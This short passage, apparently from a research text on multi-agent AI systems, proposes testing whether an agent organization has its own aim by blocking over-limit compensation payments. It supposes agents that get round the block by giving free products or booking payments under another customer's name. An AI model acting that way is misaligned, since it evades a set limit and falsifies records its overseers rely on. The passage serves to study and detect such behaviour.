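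To test whether an organization has an aim, researchers could change the circumstances and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. In the compensation example, they could block any payment that would take the total over the limit. If the agents then stopped, the overspending was a side effect of their separate rules. If they instead offered free products or entered the payments under another customer's name, the organization would be behaving as if it had a goal. The researchers would then have to give each agent the full record and ask what it would do alone. If each agent made the same choices, the aim would belong to the agents and not only to the organization.
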